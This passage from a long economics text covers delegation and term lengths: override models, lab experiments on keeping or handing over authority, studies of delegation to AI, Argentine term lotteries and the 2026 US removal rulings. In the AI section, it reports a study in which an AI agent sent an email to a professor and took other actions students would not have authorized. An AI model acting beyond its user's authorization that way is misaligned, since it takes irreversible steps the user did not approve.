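They compare the rule to the way firms approve investments. A division can carry on as usual or propose an investment big enough to clear a hurdle, which head office may then approve. Firms can tolerate some unpredictability in these approvals, but a lottery over the powers of a central bank or court would be harder to defend because it would make decisions less predictable.

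### An override that nobody uses

Caps and budgets have to be set in advance, whereas an override lets the principal react to events. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a conservative central banker, as Rogoff recommended, but can dismiss or overrule the banker at a cost. The banker follows their own judgement in normal times but gives way after an extreme shock, just enough to avoid being overruled.

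Suppose that the government's loss is the square of the gap between the actual interest rate and its ideal rate, and that overriding the banker adds 4 to that loss. The government will then tolerate a rate up to 2 percentage points from its ideal. If the banker wants 5% and the government wants 4%, the banker sets 5%. If a deep recession makes the government want 0%, the banker sets 2%. The government's loss is then 4, the same as if it overrode the banker, so it gains nothing by overriding. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, emphasises that the government gets this flexibility without ever incurring the added loss from an override.

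How much the government loses by overriding the banker matters a great deal. If it lost nothing, the banker would always have to do what the government wanted, and the government's temptation to inflate would return. If overriding were impossible, the banker would ignore even a catastrophe. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, explain that allowing overrides, with the right loss to the government and the right banker, is better than appointing either a banker with society's preferences or a strict banker whom nobody can overrule.

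They doubt that governments can arrange this. A government would have to choose the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely. The public would also have to believe that the government would intervene in a crisis but never in normal times. New Zealand, like Britain, lets its government override the central bank in a crisis, but people may disagree about what counts as one, and an opportunistic government could exploit that.

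The banker must also judge the cost correctly. In the example, a banker who thought it was 9 would set a rate of 3%, and the government would overrule them. As of 2020, British governments had never used their power. This is consistent with Lohmann's model, but it would also be true if nobody took the threat seriously.

Lohmann argues that a government's audiences impose the penalty for interfering. Voters can remove a government, and they notice when it sacks a central banker, but few can tell a justified intervention from an opportunistic one. Financial experts can tell the difference but cannot punish the government as severely. A well-designed institution therefore answers to several audiences. Lohmann's example is Germany's Bundesbank, which regularly missed its monetary targets and explained why to specialists, yet kept its reputation.

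Mihov and Sibert propose a committee of two members with overlapping terms, which needs no override. Some members always vote for zero inflation, and others would like to use inflation to raise output, but nobody can tell them apart at first. A new member who would like to use inflation may still vote for zero when a shock is small, to gain a reputation for toughness, but when a shock is large the reputation isn't worth the sacrifice. The committee therefore tends to ignore small shocks and respond to large ones, much like Lohmann's banker.

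### When preferences drift under a written rule

A cap protects the principal against the bias the agent had when the term began. Laussel and Long concede in a footnote that the writer of a constitution may match the median voter only at first. For example, an agent in the standard case might have a bias of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, and the principal's ideal point might then move by 0.3 in every state while the agent's stays the same.

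| Change in the principal's ideal point | Loss with the old cap | Best new limit | Loss with the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0087 | Cap at 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Down by 0.3 | 0.147 | Cap at 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Up by 0.3 | 0.051 | Floor at 0.5 | 0.029 |

After the downward move, the principal would lose less by taking the decision back, even without knowing the state (a loss of 0.083). After the upward move, the agent is too cautious rather than too ambitious, and the principal would lose less by removing the old cap (a loss of 0.04).

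A principal can prepare for changes in what the agent wants by narrowing the range of actions the agent may take over time. In Laussel and Long's example, if the agent's possible bias grows from 0.5 to 1 unit in either direction during the term, the range should shrink from 3.5 units to 3.

This does not work for drift in the principal's own preferences. Suppose the agent wants y, and the principal will want y + D, where D is the drift since the appointment. D averages zero and has nothing to do with y. If the agent chooses x from the delegation set, then

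average loss = average of (x − y)² + Var(D)

The first term is already zero if the agent can choose freely, and no delegation set affects the second term. A limit helps when the agent's bias is unknown because an extreme request is partly evidence of that bias, but the request is not evidence of how the principal's preferences have changed. An expiry date does stop the loss from that change from growing.

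Budgets make the choice of term harder because they work better when they cover more decisions. Suppose an agent with an unknown constant bias makes one decision per period under a fixed budget, and the principal's ideal point follows a random walk with a variance of 0.01 per period. Even if appointments cost nothing, the best term is five periods, with an average loss of 0.058. The average loss is 0.083 for a one-period term, because a budget for a single decision leaves the agent no choice, and 0.069 for a ten-period term, because the budget is out of date for much of the term. Budgets therefore give the principal a reason to choose longer terms that the simple term-length formula leaves out.

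An override can partly replace a time limit, because the range of decisions the government will tolerate moves with its preferences. In the interest-rate example, the government's loss never exceeds 4, however far its wishes drift. In the earlier illustration of term length, adding an override that carries a loss of 4 raises the best term from four periods to about ten if the moves in preferences follow a normal distribution. But people forecasting policy must then forecast the government's wishes as well, which reduces the predictability that a long term is supposed to provide.

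Lohmann also recommends designing institutions so that they can break down with little harm once they are out of date. The German word for this is *Sollbruchstelle*, the part of a machine that is meant to fail under stress to protect the rest. Germany reorganised its central banking system in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting the economy, whereas leaving the gold standard was extremely costly for countries. A fixed term provides such a breaking point without requiring anyone to prove that the old rule has stopped working.

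## Experiments on whether people hand over too many decisions

The models assume that a principal hands over a decision whenever that serves its own interests. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, with people playing for real money. People mostly delegate less than would earn them the most on average. They are much more willing to delegate when it protects them from blame.

### A card game about authority

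In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) designed a game in which delegating is profitable only under some conditions. Across all versions, 504 people took part, most of them students in Zurich. A session of the main game lasted about an hour, and participants earned $35 on average.

A principal and an agent face 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is worth 40 points to the principal, another is worth 40 to the agent, and 33 pay nothing. The game runs for ten rounds with randomly chosen partners. At the start of each round, the principal decides whether to hand over authority for that round. Each player then chooses a probability of learning what all the cards are and pays 25 points times the square of that probability, so a 50% chance costs 6.25 points. The player without authority can recommend a card, but the player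 with authority picks the single card that counts for both.

Delegation makes the agent search harder, because the principal can no longer overrule them. It also saves the principal some of the cost of searching. But an agent who knows the cards will pick their own favourite, so how much the principal gains or loses by delegating depends mainly on what that card pays the principal. Fehr and colleagues set this payoff at 20 points in two versions of the experiment and 35 in the other two. They also varied what the agent earns from the principal's favourite card. The predictions in the table assume that both players maximize their expected earnings.

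| Principal's points from the agent's favourite card | Agent's points from the principal's favourite card | Principal's predicted earnings: keep / delegate | Principal's actual earnings: keep / delegate | How often principals delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 20.1 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 17.6 | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 20.1 / 17.3 | 19.0 / 15.0 | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 23.3 / 24.0 | 19.1 / 24.9 | 35.5% |
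| 35 | 20 | 23.3 / 25.6 | 18.4 / 26.6 | 42.7% |

When the agent's favourite card paid the principal 20 points, principals should never have delegated, but they delegated about 15% of the time, mostly in one-round trials. When it paid 35 points, they should always have delegated, but did so only about 40% of the time. Even in the version where delegation paid best, 40% of principals never tried it.

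In that version, principals who delegated earned 45% more than those who didn't, and their agents earned more as well. Principals chose for themselves whether to delegate, so those who did may also have played better in other ways. Still, the principals who delegated earned close to what the theory predicts for anyone who delegates.

Principals who kept authority did much worse than predicted, partly because their agents searched too little. In the same version, agents without authority should have bought a 35% chance of learning the cards, but they bought 17% on average. Half the time they didn't search at all, although a 5% chance cost only 0.06 points. Players with authority, whether principals or agents, tended to search more than was worthwhile.

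### A taste for control, or a mistake

Pessimism about how hard agents would search explains little of principals' reluctance to delegate. Fehr and colleagues asked principals what they expected agents to do with and without authority, and calculated which choice would have paid better if those expectations were right. In the version where delegation paid best, 92% of the decisions to keep authority were worse for the principal, given their own expectations, than delegating and then searching sensibly. Three quarters were worse even than delegating and not searching at all.

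Inexperience does not explain most of it either. In a 50-round version with 32 principals and a larger reward for delegating, delegation became more common over the first 25 rounds and then levelled off at 56.5%.

Principals seemed to particularly dislike being overruled. A principal who has delegated gets the same points from the agent's favourite card whether or not they know what the other cards were. Yet principals who had learned the cards and then watched the agent choose differently were less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to regret, because such a principal knows they would have found their own favourite card if they had kept authority.

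They tested this explanation with two 25-round versions of the game. When principals could not search after delegating, and so could never be overruled, they delegated 67% of the time. When they could search, they delegated only 41% of the time, even though delegating was more profitable in that version. The two versions had only 28 and 32 participants, half of them principals, and their payoffs also differed. Fear of being overruled can't be the only reason for keeping authority, because principals who could not be overruled still kept it a third of the time.

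In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a way to measure how much people value control itself. A principal first states the least effort an agent must commit to before the principal will hand over a decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive. The experimenters then offer the same person the chances and payoffs from each option as two lotteries, with no decision to make and no agent involved. If the person values the lottery from delegating more highly, the difference measures what the right to decide was worth to them. The difference can't come from misjudging the agent, because the person knows the odds, or from dislike of risk, because the same person values both lotteries. Most participants put a positive value on the right itself.

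*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports the same kind of preference in France and Japan and separates three possible motives: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. This result fits Fehr and colleagues' regret explanation better than a dislike of interference, because a principal who would have found the right card alone has reason to regret relying on someone else.

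### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, removed the conflict of interest. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the odds, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control, which Owens and colleagues call the control premium.

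The working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the method. The 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, were to take a ten-question quiz of logic puzzles. Most first saw each question for 15 seconds, along with the questions their partner would answer, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They had a financial incentive to estimate honestly. They then made a series of choices between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner correctly answered a different question. While choosing, they could see their earlier estimates but not the questions.

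The estimates separate overconfidence from a preference for control. Participants chose themselves 59.9% of the time. With accurate beliefs and no interest in control, they would have done so half the time. Their actual beliefs would have justified 56.3%, so overconfidence accounts for 6.3 percentage points of the excess, and beliefs can't explain the other 3.6.

Most people gave up control when keeping it became expensive. When the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, although their beliefs justified doing so only 53.8% of the time. When the estimates differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19 on a bet with an expected value of about $8, depending on how Owens and colleagues treat people who never knowingly chose the worse bet. By the stricter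 method, only 18 of the 69 people with consistent choices paid for control and six paid to avoid it, so a large part of the premium came from a minority.

A further 22 participants chose without estimating probabilities. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, the same rate as in the published article. Owens and colleagues suspect that people find it harder to choose the worse bet when they can see their own estimates. If so, the figures for the other participants understate how much people will give up for control in ordinary life, where few write down the odds before deciding.

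Another possible explanation is that people avoid betting on a partner because they know less about the partner than about themselves. But giving participants more information about the partner's ability and the difficulty of the question did not reduce the average person's premium.

Only part of this reluctance is a mistake. Overconfident participants misjudge the odds and would presumably want to be corrected, but participants who knowingly give up a dollar to rely on their own answer are paying for something they want.

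The person given a decision may not want it either. *Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2013) reports a game with 130 participants in which agents did not favour delegation and found making the decision rather burdensome. Most models of fixed-term delegation assume that an agent will accept the job.

### Delegating to avoid blame

None of the participants in these experiments had to answer to anyone for their choice. Delegation looks different when a decision harms other people.

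*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that principals feel less responsible for what an agent does, while agents feel they are only carrying out orders. These agents depended on principals to hire them, so they had a reason to be as selfish as the principal wanted. An independent agent with a fixed term would have less reason to do so.

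In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a decision also shifts the blame for it. In each group of four, one player chose between giving everyone 5 points and an unfair split, which gave 9 points each to that player and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. The first player could also pass the choice to the second. In some versions, one receiver could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the others. Each point was worth about $2.40.

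When the second player made the unfair choice, receivers punished that player and largely spared the first player, who had delegated the decision. First players delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't. The second player had no better information or skill, and both players earned the same as each other from either split, so the usual reasons for delegating can't explain the difference. The two versions had 144 and 140 participants, and each person played once.

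About 40% of those who received the choice picked the unfair split. Someone who delegated could therefore expect 6.6 points before any punishment (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5), compared with 5 from choosing the fair split. Choosing the unfair split directly gave 9 points minus the punishment, so delegating was better if receivers would deduct more than about 2.4 points for an openly unfair choice. Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegating was the most profitable option, so these participants did not delegate too much, judged by their own earnings.

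When the first person delegated, each receiver could expect 3.4 points, not counting the effects of punishment. This is less than they would get from a fair choice by the first person and more than from an unfair one, so whether delegation harmed them depends on what the first person would otherwise have chosen.

In a ten-round version with 96 participants, receivers kept punishing mainly whoever made the choice, rather than the person who had delegated it, and delegation became more common over time. People could also shift some blame by leaving the choice to the roll of a die, but less than by leaving it to a person. When delegating was the only way to reach the unfair split, receivers blamed the person who delegated slightly more.

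Alesina and Tabellini rely on a similar effect to explain why politicians delegate risky tasks, but they argue that voters still blame politicians who keep some control. In this experiment, anyone who delegated gave up the decision completely, so it can't show how much blame a government escapes when it appoints the agent, writes the mandate and keeps the power to overrule the agent.

A politician could therefore want to keep a decision they would enjoy making and hand over one that will anger voters. The average taste for control measured in a card game is weak evidence of which motive is stronger in a particular case.

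### Legislators facing an uncertain election

*Strategic Delegation?* reports an experiment on US state legislators and legislative staff. It comes closer to the political models than experiments in which students play with cards, because those students have no rival who might take over the decision after an election. When respondents faced electoral uncertainty, they became more likely to insulate a government programme from political control by handing it to an independent agency, or to several agencies that would run it together.

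Moe's insurance argument and Hefeker's model both predict an effect in this direction. The evidence is useful because the respondents work in legislatures and the researcher varied the uncertainty separately from other features of real elections. But each respondent answered under more than one condition and may have guessed what the researcher expected.

The experiment also can't show that legislators delegate too much. Respondents stated a preference about a programme and did not bear the consequences, so there are no payoffs from which to calculate the best choice for them or for society. The experiment doesn't test Hefeker's claim that governments delegate for too long, because a legislator may prefer an independent agency without wanting to appoint its head for eight years.

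### Handing decisions to AI

Experiments on AI usually test whether people rely on a system's answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people made 7,200 choices between accepting an AI system's output and acting on their own. The tasks were checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the outputs so that the system had a fixed accuracy on each task.

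People relied on the system mainly according to how accurate they believed it was. These beliefs carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 percentage points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, although the system's accuracy differed between tasks. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The role of self-confidence is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports that more confident people relied on the system less, even when they held the same belief about its accuracy, while its introduction reports no such effect.

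Slow learning can lead to too much or too little delegation. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time without help. If they start by believing the system is right 80% of the time, and the evidence should lower this to 55%, making only half the correction leaves them at 67.5%, so they keep delegating although they would do better alone. If they start at 40% and the evidence should raise this to 75%, they reach only 57.5% and keep doing the work themselves, although they would do better delegating. Biswas and colleagues compare people's beliefs, but not their earnings, with the ideal, so the experiment doesn't show which error is more common or how much either one reduces earnings.

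An AI agent that acts on its own can also disappoint users who have no complaint about its accuracy. Pochampally, An and Chen (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student was paid $20 for about 45 minutes. The files were invented and the email account was set up for testing, so no real professor received a message.

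The students' trust depended on the task. They readily let the agent look for a payment deadline or plan a schedule. When it drafted and sent an email to a professor, their trust averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their wish for it to ask first averaged 4.65. They did not react the same way when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, even though the stakes were higher.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for what students felt when the agent did something they would not have authorized. Students reported it even when they rated the result as a success. Those with a well-written email, for example, had lost only the chance to approve it. The regret in the card game was different, because principals there knew they would have ended up with a better card if they had kept authority.

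Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because an email is irreversible and visible to other people. Only one task had these features, so the study can't separate their effects from each other or from those of anything else specific to emailing a professor. Twenty students from one department are also too few to show how common the reaction is.

In a larger survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults with some experience of AI about 45 possible uses in nine areas of life, with each person rating one use from each area. The survey recorded only what people said they would delegate. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the AI agent, had already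 used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no separate difference after accounting for these and other factors.

Communication was among the areas the survey's respondents were most willing to automate, yet sending an email troubled the Virginia Tech students most. The samples and tasks differ, but people may also overestimate how much authority they want to give an AI agent until they see it use that authority. In written answers, many of the survey's respondents wanted an AI agent to do most of the work while a person supervised it or made the final decision. In the terms of the delegation models, they wanted a wide delegation set and an easy override.

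None of these three studies compares the decisions people delegate to AI with the choices that would have earned them the most. Some older experiments come closer. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* reports that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2016 that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the result. As in the card game, people gave up better results to keep some control. An algorithm that makes one type of prediction is easy to compare with a person, but to test an AI agent that handles someone's email for a year, an experimenter would first have to decide what a good result is.

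### Governments and longer terms

Valuing control for its own sake could partly offset the excessive delegation that Hefeker predicts. In the two-party example, the government wanted its agent to serve for six periods and society wanted one. Suppose the governing party also values making the decision itself, at 6 units for each period it holds office. It holds office half the time, so control is worth an average of 3 units per period, and its preferred term falls from six periods to four. The preferred term would fall to one period only if control were worth more than 14 units per period in office, which is close to the 16 units the party loses whenever its rival governs.

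The experiments can't provide a realistic value for this calculation. We can't infer how much a minister wants to set interest rates from a premium of a dollar on a quiz question, and people who reach high office may care about control much more than the average student. Fehr and colleagues suggest that a taste for authority strengthens the case for term limits, because politicians may otherwise hold on to power for longer than is good for society. Such politicians may also resist delegating power, even when an independent agency would do better.

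A larger gap is that none of these experiments varies how long the agent keeps authority or changes what the principal wants partway through. Even in the 50-round card game, a principal who regretted delegating could take authority back in the next round, which a fixed term would prevent. Principals who know they can't take authority back might delegate even less, or they might get used to being overruled and stop minding it.

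The closest evidence on longer relationships comes from outside the laboratory. *Delegation in Long-Term Relationships* (Schütte and Wichardt, 2012) models a principal who works with the same agent for two periods. Because behavior in the first period affects the agent's wage in the second, a biased agent has a reason to behave well at first, so the principal delegates more often. Consistent with this, temporary workers in German survey data report less autonomy than others. But temporary jobs may differ from permanent ones in many other ways, and the principal's preferences don't change in the model.

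Studies of AI have the same gap. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose studying delegation through experiments in which people and AI agents interact repeatedly. They treat the link between short experiments and long-run behaviour as an open question.

The card game could test both a fixed term and a change in preferences with its existing payoffs. Suppose a principal must choose at the start whether to hand over authority for all ten rounds. The agent's favourite card pays the principal 35 points at first but only 20 from some later round, while the principal's favourite pays the agent 20 throughout. Based on predicted earnings, a principal who delegates gains 2.3 points per round before the change and loses 2.8 per round after it. A principal who knows when the change will come should therefore delegate only if at least six rounds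 come before it. An experimenter could compare people's choices with that cut-off, and then withhold the date of the change, since a government would not know it either.

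## Evidence from central banks, courts, regulators and elected offices

Experimenters can't set how long someone holds public office, but Argentina has twice assigned its legislators terms of different lengths by lot. American states have lengthened their governors' terms at different times, which allows a less exact comparison. Both cases involve elected officials, so they are better evidence of how people behave in a longer term than of whether a government should give one to an independent agent.

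### Terms drawn by lot

When Argentina returned to democracy in December 1983, all 254 members of its lower house took office together. Deputies normally serve four years, and half the seats come up for election every two years. To start this rotation, half of the new deputies had to serve only two years. The parties split their members from each province into two groups, as evenly as they could, and a public draw in January 1984 then decided which group would get the longer term.

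Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, compared the two groups over the next two years, while both sat in the same chamber. Because terms were assigned at random, any difference should come from the length of the term and not from the kind of person who seeks a longer one. Where the table gives a range, the figure depends on whether the comparison adjusts for age, party and similar characteristics.

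| Measure | How much more the four-year deputies did | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at full sessions | 3% | Yes |
| Attendance at committees | 12% | Yes |
| Committee bills signed | 14–19% | Yes |
| Speeches | 13–30% | Not consistently |
| Bills introduced | 14–20% | Marginally |
| Own bills that became law | About 100% | Yes |

The last figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the average two-year deputy got only about 0.7 bills passed. Disappointment at drawing the short term probably doesn't fully explain why those deputies worked less, since the gap lasted well beyond the few months it should have taken for disappointment to wear off.

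In 2001 a constitutional reform required Argentina to renew its whole Senate, and 71 senators drew lots for terms of two, four or six years. Senators with four or six years introduced 49% more bills than those with two, and six-year senators introduced 81% more than four-year ones. If the three groups were the same size, four-year senators introduced only about 6% more bills than two-year senators, while six-year senators introduced nearly twice as many. The analysis covered only 65 senators, so this pattern could easily be due to chance. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, combines measures of effort into an index. A summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, reports that longer terms raised this index by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate.

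Campaigning does not seem to explain why legislators with shorter terms performed worse. If it did, the gap between deputies should have widened in the second year and been larger for those who had to travel to distant provinces. Dal Bó and Rossi found no clear sign of either. The six-year senators also outperformed the four-year ones during their first two years, when neither group had an election to fight.

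They think the legislators treated effort as an investment. A bill took an average of 327 days to pass after a deputy introduced it, and only a quarter of the deputies won re-election. A typical bill therefore had time to pass before the term ended only if a deputy introduced it in the first 55% of a two-year term or the first 78% of a four-year term. Deputies near the top of their party's list, who could expect to stay in office anyway, responded less to a longer term on several of the measures, which is consistent with this explanation.

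The technocrat in Eggertsson and Le Borgne's model has the same motive, and learns the job early because nobody can dismiss them before the second period. A final stretch in which new projects are no longer worth starting comes once per agent, so it works like a higher appointment cost, K, in the simple formula for the best term. If it raises K from 8 to 12.5, the best term rises from four periods to five.

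None of this shows that voters got policies they liked better. One deputy, Domingo Purita, introduced 123 bills and saw one pass, while another, Jesús Rodríguez, introduced a single bill, which passed. Bill counts can't show which of them served voters better. Titiunik (2016) studied three US state senates that, like Argentina, assigned terms by chance, and Dal Bó and Rossi note that her earlier results for Arkansas and Texas point in the same direction as theirs.

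### Governors with four years instead of two

Between 1941 and 1992, voters in 21 American states approved constitutional amendments that extended the governor's term from two years to four. The longer terms were not assigned at random. *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) compares each of these states with others that still had two-year terms at the time.

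Rhode Island, for example, voted in 1992 to lengthen its governor's two-year term. New Hampshire and Vermont were the only other states that still had two-year terms, so they are its comparison group for the ten years before the reform and the ten years after. Suppose spending rose from 9% to 10% of the economy in Rhode Island and from 8% to 9.5% in the other two states. The estimated effect of the longer term would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the reform, spending in Rhode Island would have followed the same trend as in the comparison states.

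Across all the reforms, four-year terms reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP (approximated by personal income, because older GDP figures for states don't exist). States spent an average of 7.4% of GDP before the reform, so the larger estimate means spending fell by about 7%. Deficits hardly changed, which isn't surprising because most states must balance their budgets.

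These estimates are less secure than the Argentine ones. The effect on revenue is similar in size but no longer statistically significant once Cipullo and colleagues include all their control variables. They also calculate the margin of error by grouping observations by state and presidential term. Grouping by state alone would be more cautious and probably widen the margins, though they argue it would overstate the uncertainty.

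Voters usually approved the amendment on the same day as they elected a governor, who then served one last two-year term. In an earlier study, Klarin found that spending and revenue fell by 6%, starting as soon as voters had approved the reform, before any governor had served a longer term. This timing suggests that governors were responding to the next election, which would now give the winner four years in office instead of two. Cipullo and colleagues likewise find that the effect comes from governors who were allowed to run again. It was stronger where elections were close, and where more households had owned a radio in 1930 and voters were therefore probably better informed.

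A governor of the Bank of England can't serve a second term, so this incentive doesn't exist for them. The effect on state budgets is therefore a poor guide to what an independent agent would do with a longer term. The Argentine result is more applicable, because an official who can't be reappointed has even more reason to consider how many years remain. Four-year terms also attracted candidates for state governor who were more likely to have a college degree and had more political experience. A long term at a regulator could attract stronger applicants in the same way.

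Whether the smaller budgets were an improvement depends on how much voters wanted the states to spend. Governors with four-year terms were more likely to cut budgets during booms, which helps to stabilise the economy. But they spent as much as governors with two-year terms in election years and less in other years, so their budgets also swung more. Cipullo and colleagues count these swings as added uncertainty. However, swings that follow the electoral calendar are fairly easy to foresee, so they may do little harm to predictability as the delegation models define it.

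Neither study measures preference drift, which is the main drawback of long terms in the models. A governor who loses touch with voters can be out of office within two or four years, depending on the length of the term, but a central banker may stay for eight.

### Which governments delegate

If governments delegate as insurance, they should give up more control when they might lose power and when their rivals want something very different. This can be tested in American states because they choose and retain judges in different ways, some of which leave judges much more independent of politicians than others. *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?* (Hanssen, 2004) found that courts tend to be more independent in states with stronger electoral competition and larger differences between the parties.

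That fits Hefeker's model, but it would also be consistent with governments doing exactly what society wanted. In the two-party example, greater polarization lengthened both society's preferred term and the government's. Close elections also make policy harder to predict, which gives society its own reason to want an independent agent. A correlation between competition and independence can therefore support the insurance motive, but it doesn't show that anyone delegated too much.

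A sharper test would compare governments that expect to lose with governments that expect to win by the same margin. In the two-party example, a government wants a longer term when it expects to lose, but society's preferred term is the same in both cases because the outcome is equally uncertain. If real governments grant longer terms shortly before likely defeats than before equally likely victories, society's interest in predictability can't explain the difference.

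Evidence from other countries supports the theory less. *The Effectiveness of Macroeconomic Commitment in Weak(er) Institutional Environments* (Gollwitzer and Quintyn, 2010) finds that independent agencies are rare where the theory most strongly predicts them. One possible reason is that governments with the most to fear from their successors may also be the least able to bind them. As in the two-party example, a grant of authority provides little insurance if the next government can freely repeal or ignore it.

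Existing agencies are a poor sample of the cases in which governments would have liked to delegate, because most of them are in countries where the law partly constrains the next government.

### Removing agents before their terms end

Even in the United States, a fixed term turned out to be less binding than its wording suggests. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had given the commission's five members seven-year terms and allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. This is an unusually clear case of a new principal removing agents because it wanted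 something different.

Slaughter sued and lost. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the protection from removal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who answers to the voters and must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power. In the language of delegation, the Court decided that the principal is the current president, not the Congress that wrote the seven-year term into law.

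The same day, the justices ruled differently on the central bank. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss one member, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over allegations that she made false statements in mortgage documents before she joined the board. Cook, whose term runs to 2038, denies the allegations. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that the for-cause protection for board members is constitutional, and that a president must give members notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removing them.

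The Supreme Court majority did not define "cause", but it required a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. It distinguished real unfitness for the job from an effort to find a "more congenial" replacement. This is close to the difference between an agent who has proved unfit and a principal whose preferences have changed, and only the first is supposed to justify removal.

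In practice the two are hard to separate, because a president who dislikes a governor's votes can go looking for misconduct. Cook says this happened to her, and that she was targeted for refusing to give in on interest rates. Trump called the ruling strictly procedural and promised "appropriate action immediately", according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). The majority worried that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, governors would vote with that risk in mind. They would then behave in ordinary times as the banker in Lohmann's model does in emergencies, giving way just enough to keep the job.

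### What the rulings leave of a fixed term

A seven-year term at the Federal Trade Commission still limits how long an appointment lasts, but the president can now remove commissioners before their terms end. They keep their authority but are no longer independent of the president. The ruling covers only this agency, but dozens of others have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as legally precarious. The justices left open what happens to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and to junior officials appointed by agency heads.

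The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The majority justified the exception on historical grounds, reasoning that the first Congress created a national bank free of presidential control and that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. Future courts may therefore ask whether an agency resembles an institution from the 1790s. Economists would instead ask whether the government has an incentive to break its promises, or how much firms rely on stable policy. Central banks qualify for protection under both approaches, but a nuclear safety regulator has no eighteenth-century counterpart, however strong the economic case for protecting its members. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should escape the rule, and Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension"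 between the two decisions.

The effect of staggered terms depends on this exception. The seven governors serve 14-year terms, so one seat opens every two years if everyone serves a full term. A president then fills two seats in four years and needs two terms to appoint a majority. A president who could dismiss governors at will could replace all seven at once, and the board would no longer smooth policy as Waller's model describes. Governors can also affect when seats open by choosing when to leave. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that Jerome Powell, the board's former chair, has apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary member so that Trump can't fill his seat.

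Whether an official stays in office during a lawsuit matters almost as much as who wins it. Slaughter was out of office for most of the time between her dismissal and the ruling, a period of fifteen months, or more than a sixth of a seven-year term. She could not have got that time back even if she had won. Cook, however, kept voting during her case. The Congressional Research Service reads the *Cook* ruling as confirming that a court may keep an official in place if the removal was probably unlawful. This may be the most valuable protection for an official with a short term, because a slow case could otherwise use up most of that term.

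### Taking the power back

Dismissing an agent leaves the authority in place for a more agreeable successor. A legislature can also withdraw the authority itself, as elected officials tried to do in some of Thatcher's cases. Congress has a new reason to try after *Slaughter*. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given the agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them.

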